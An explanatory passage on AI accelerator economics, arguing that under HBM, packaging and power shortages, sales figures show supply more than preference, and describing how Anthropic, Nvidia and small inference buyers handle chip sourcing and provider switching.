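During a shortage, strong sales are weak evidence that customers prefer a chip. HBM is scarce, and chips that use it also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks closely enough to exchange data at high speed. Finished chips need a data centre with enough power. A shortage at any of these stages limits how many chips companies can use.

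Suppose a GPU costs $2.26 an hour to own and run and produces tokens worth $6, while a rival chip costs $2 and produces tokens worth $3. The GPU is better, with a profit of $3.74 an hour compared with $1 for the rival. But if every GPU is already sold, a company with spare electrical power will still buy the rival chip. Both chips then sell out, and the sales figures mainly show how many of each the manufacturers could make.

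Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. Reuters describes Anthropic's decision to build a chip design team as a response to the shortage, and the company plans to keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic also gets capacity from smaller cloud companies and leases some from competitors. A company that could choose freely might use fewer kinds of chip, since each kind needs its own software and testing.

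The best chip also depends on which resource is scarce. When power is short, a buyer wants the most tokens per megawatt, and early results favour Jalapeño over Rubin. When HBM is short, Groq's and Cerebras's chips have an advantage whatever their efficiency, because they don't use it. Among chips that use HBM, a Rubin GPU can generate more tokens per gigabyte than a TPU 8i when bandwidth is the limit, because it reads its HBM faster.

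Nvidia can also secure parts before its rivals. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If these cover much of the available memory and packaging, a rival with a better design may be unable to make enough chips. Sales will be a better measure of which chips customers prefer once supply catches up and customers can turn chips down.

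### How small buyers can switch

A company with a small inference bill can rent a hosted model service that runs on specialised chips, without designing or porting anything itself. Its software sends prompts over the internet and receives answers, and the provider charges by the token. The provider also chooses the chips, writes the kernels and fixes the faults.

A customer switching provider usually has to change the service's address, the access key and the model's name, then test whether the answers are still good enough. The prompts may not need to change if the new provider runs the same open model. If a company with a yearly bill of $1 million spends $50,000 on testing and moves to a service that is 20% cheaper, it recovers the testing cost in three months. Running a second chip platform would cost $3.8 million a year, nearly four times the company's whole bill.

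Many small customers have already switched without noticing. Anthropic may process a Claude user's request on a TPU, a Trainium chip or an Nvidia GPU, and the customer's code stays the same. Providers also combine demand from many customers. A thousand companies that each spend $2 million a year could not coordinate the design of a chip, but a provider that handles all their work spends enough to consider designing one.

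Small customers don't automatically get the savings. A provider with cheaper chips can leave its prices unchanged and keep the difference as profit, particularly if no one else offers the model. Competition is more likely to lower prices for open models, because customers can compare several services. Customers also can't see most hardware changes, so they need to keep testing the answers. Anthropic's compiler fault on TPUs, for example, affected people who hadn't chosen to use TPUs.
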